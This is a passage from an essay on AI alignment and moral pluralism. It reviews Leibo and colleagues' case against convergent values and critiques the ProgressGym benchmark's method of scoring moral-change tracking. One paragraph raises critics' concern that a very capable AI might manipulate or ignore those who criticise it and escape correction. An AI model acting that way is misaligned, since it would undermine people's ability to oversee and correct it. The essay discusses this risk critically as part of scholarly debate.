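Leibo and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, object to an assumption they see in coherent extrapolated volition and much other work on AI safety. The assumption, which they call the Axiom of Rational Convergence, is that rational people with enough time, information and freedom from bias would eventually agree on a single set of values. In their 2025 paper, they compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines, which geometers can replace to get a different but equally consistent geometry. They want to see what follows for AI if people treat disagreement as permanent.

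Part of their case is the empirical claim that some disagreements persist among people with plenty of education, information and time to think. Communities also differ over what makes an argument convincing, and may rely on experiments, sacred texts or the wisdom of elders, so they may not agree on how to settle a dispute. This evidence is suggestive at best, because nobody has ever reasoned under ideal conditions. Survey data on convergence are mixed and don't settle the question either.

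Leibo and colleagues use the blogger Scott Alexander's terms to contrast "mistake theory", which treats disagreements as errors, with "conflict theory", which treats many of them as real clashes of interests and values. They would ask the older question "How can we live together?" instead of asking how to align AI with human values. Their answer for AI has four parts.

| Principle | What it would mean in practice |
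|---|---|
| Contextual grounding | An AI system has information about where it is, whom it is dealing with and what people there expect |
| Community customization | Communities shape the norms of the systems they use, within limits set by the wider society |
| Continual adaptation | Systems keep learning from approval and disapproval as norms change |
| Polycentric governance | Users, developers, platforms and regulators each control some of the decisions |

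For example, a mildly offensive joke might be acceptable from an AI that helps comedy writers but unacceptable from one that provides technical support. Both could run on the same model, whose maker would keep some basic safety rules for everyone.

Some critics reply that the paper misdescribes its target. People can think that values differ without anyone being mistaken, and coherent extrapolated volition is meant to act only where human wishes agree, so it doesn't require agreement about everything. Leibo and colleagues can answer with their claim that people can't tell from inside one culture which of their values outsiders share. If they are right, any attempt to find the common ground will reflect the searchers' own culture. This is a good reason to include many cultures in the search, but it doesn't show that no common ground exists.

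Other critics worry about the power a very capable AI could have. Approval and disapproval keep people in line because people depend on one another, but such an AI might learn to manipulate or ignore those who criticise it. Leibo and colleagues recognise the danger and recommend decentralised feedback that becomes stronger when someone tries to manipulate it, but they don't explain in detail how to build it. They are more persuasive when they argue that no single person, company or AI should gain enough power to escape correction.

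A third reply is that some practices are atrocities, and that if a community considers one essential to its culture, people should oppose that community rather than seek a compromise.

That reply raises the question of whether any change can count as progress under this approach. Leibo and colleagues deny that they are relativists. They say that a quilt needs sound stitching whatever its pattern, and that progress means inventing arrangements that let very different groups coexist, settle conflicts without violence and cooperate. They therefore judge change by a fixed standard, which is whether arrangements serve this function. By that standard, the end of Europe's religious wars was progress.

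The standard has more trouble with slavery. Leibo and colleagues observe that coercion, self-interest and habit can keep a society stable even when many of its members resent the rules. A slave society in which revolt is hopeless could be stable for generations, and a movement to abolish slavery could start a war. Leibo and colleagues also want people to flourish, and they accept that principles condemning extreme acts such as war crimes are worth defending. They would have to rely on such commitments, not on stability alone, to say that a peaceful slave society is worse than a quarrelsome free one.

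Continual adaptation has a similar gap. A community's AI systems would learn its new norms whether it became kinder or crueller to outsiders. Only the limits set by the wider society would stop them from learning the crueller norms, so most of the moral judgment is made in setting those limits.

### Measuring whether AI can follow moral change

Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *ProgressGym*, worry about a different failure. AI systems learn from present-day text and preferences, and then influence their users' beliefs. If everyone in 1750 had consulted such a system, it might have strengthened their acceptance of slavery. The team wanted to train AI to keep up with moral change and, if possible, anticipate it.

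The researchers collected 38 gigabytes of text written between 1221 and 2022 and used it to adapt two sizes of a modern language model, Llama 3, to each century from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. The resulting 18 models represent the people of each period. Each model answers questions from a set of 5,104 about moral dilemmas, values and world views, and the researchers summarise its answers as scores on 19 scales. They can then measure how similar any two models are.

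The framework contains three tasks. In the "follow" task, an AI sees answers from one century after another and has to match the values of the latest. In the "predict" task, it scores more for resembling later centuries. In the "coevolve" task, the AI learns from the simulated people, who then learn from both the AI and the next century's model. The score depends on whether the simulated people move towards the values of later centuries.

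Qiu and colleagues compared an approach that keeps retraining the AI on current values with two that forecast future ones. One forecast extends a straight line through the values of the two most recent centuries. If an answer scores −1 (rejection) with the eighteenth-century model and +1 (acceptance) with the nineteenth-century model, the line predicts +3 for the twentieth, a strong preference. The other forecast fits a curve to the values of three centuries and extends it two centuries ahead. The table gives each approach's best score across the training methods the team tried. Scores are comparable only within a column.

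| Approach | Follow | Predict | Coevolve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep retraining on current values | 7.03 | 31.68 | 38.65 |
| Straight-line forecast | 6.95 | 31.33 | 36.54 |
| Curved forecast | 6.75 | 30.07 | 38.96 |

The approach that makes no predictions scored highest on the prediction task, but the differences are small, and the choice of training method often mattered more. With one common method, the straight-line forecast's score on the "follow" task fell as low as 0.58, and some combinations left the AI unable to follow instructions. Qiu and colleagues call the results exploratory and use them only to suggest hypotheses.

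The historical models are a weak substitute for historical people. On basic moral questions, the models for different centuries gave very similar answers. Some of that may reflect moral stability, but the team acknowledges that the models have limited ability to reproduce historical trends. All of them started from a system already trained on modern text. If the models barely differ across centuries, an AI that sticks to present values will look almost as good at prediction as one that can foresee moral change.

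The texts are also uneven. Nearly all are in English, and legal documents make up more than two-thirds of the collection by length. Enslaved people and peasants wrote very little of what survives. Religious language peaks in the sixteenth century and drops sharply after the seventeenth. This fits the Reformation and the Enlightenment, but a shift from sermons to court records could produce part of the pattern.

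The main limitation is in the scoring, so better data would not remove it. Suppose there were only three centuries. One AI's values have a similarity of 0.9 to the first century's and 0.5 to those of the other two, while a second AI's have a similarity of 0.9 to the last century's and 0.5 to those of the other two. For each century, the formula for the "predict" and "coevolve" tasks takes the highest similarity from that century onwards, then adds the results. The first AI gets 0.9 + 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.9, and the second gets 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.9 = 2.7. If history had run backwards, from abolition to slavery, the same formula would have given the higher score to the AI that approved of slavery.

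Qiu and colleagues' approach assumes that later values are better, although they describe it as neutral about values because it makes no assumption about the direction of moral progress. That assumption leaves it open to the objection in *Whither Moral Progress?* that even a random walk looks like progress when judged from its endpoint. An AI could earn a perfect score by following every change, including mistaken ones. To test whether it recognised improvements, the researchers would have to include some declines, use a moral standard to label them, and see whether the AI resisted them.

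New moral ideas are a further difficulty, as Qiu and colleagues acknowledge. An AI that extends trends can strengthen or weaken a concern people already have, but it is unclear how it could arrive at a new one. They suggest that AI systems able to help with moral philosophy might do better. Jamieson's schoolmate objected to haze that was in plain view but that her neighbours had not yet learned to notice, so she wasn't extending a trend in what they cared about.
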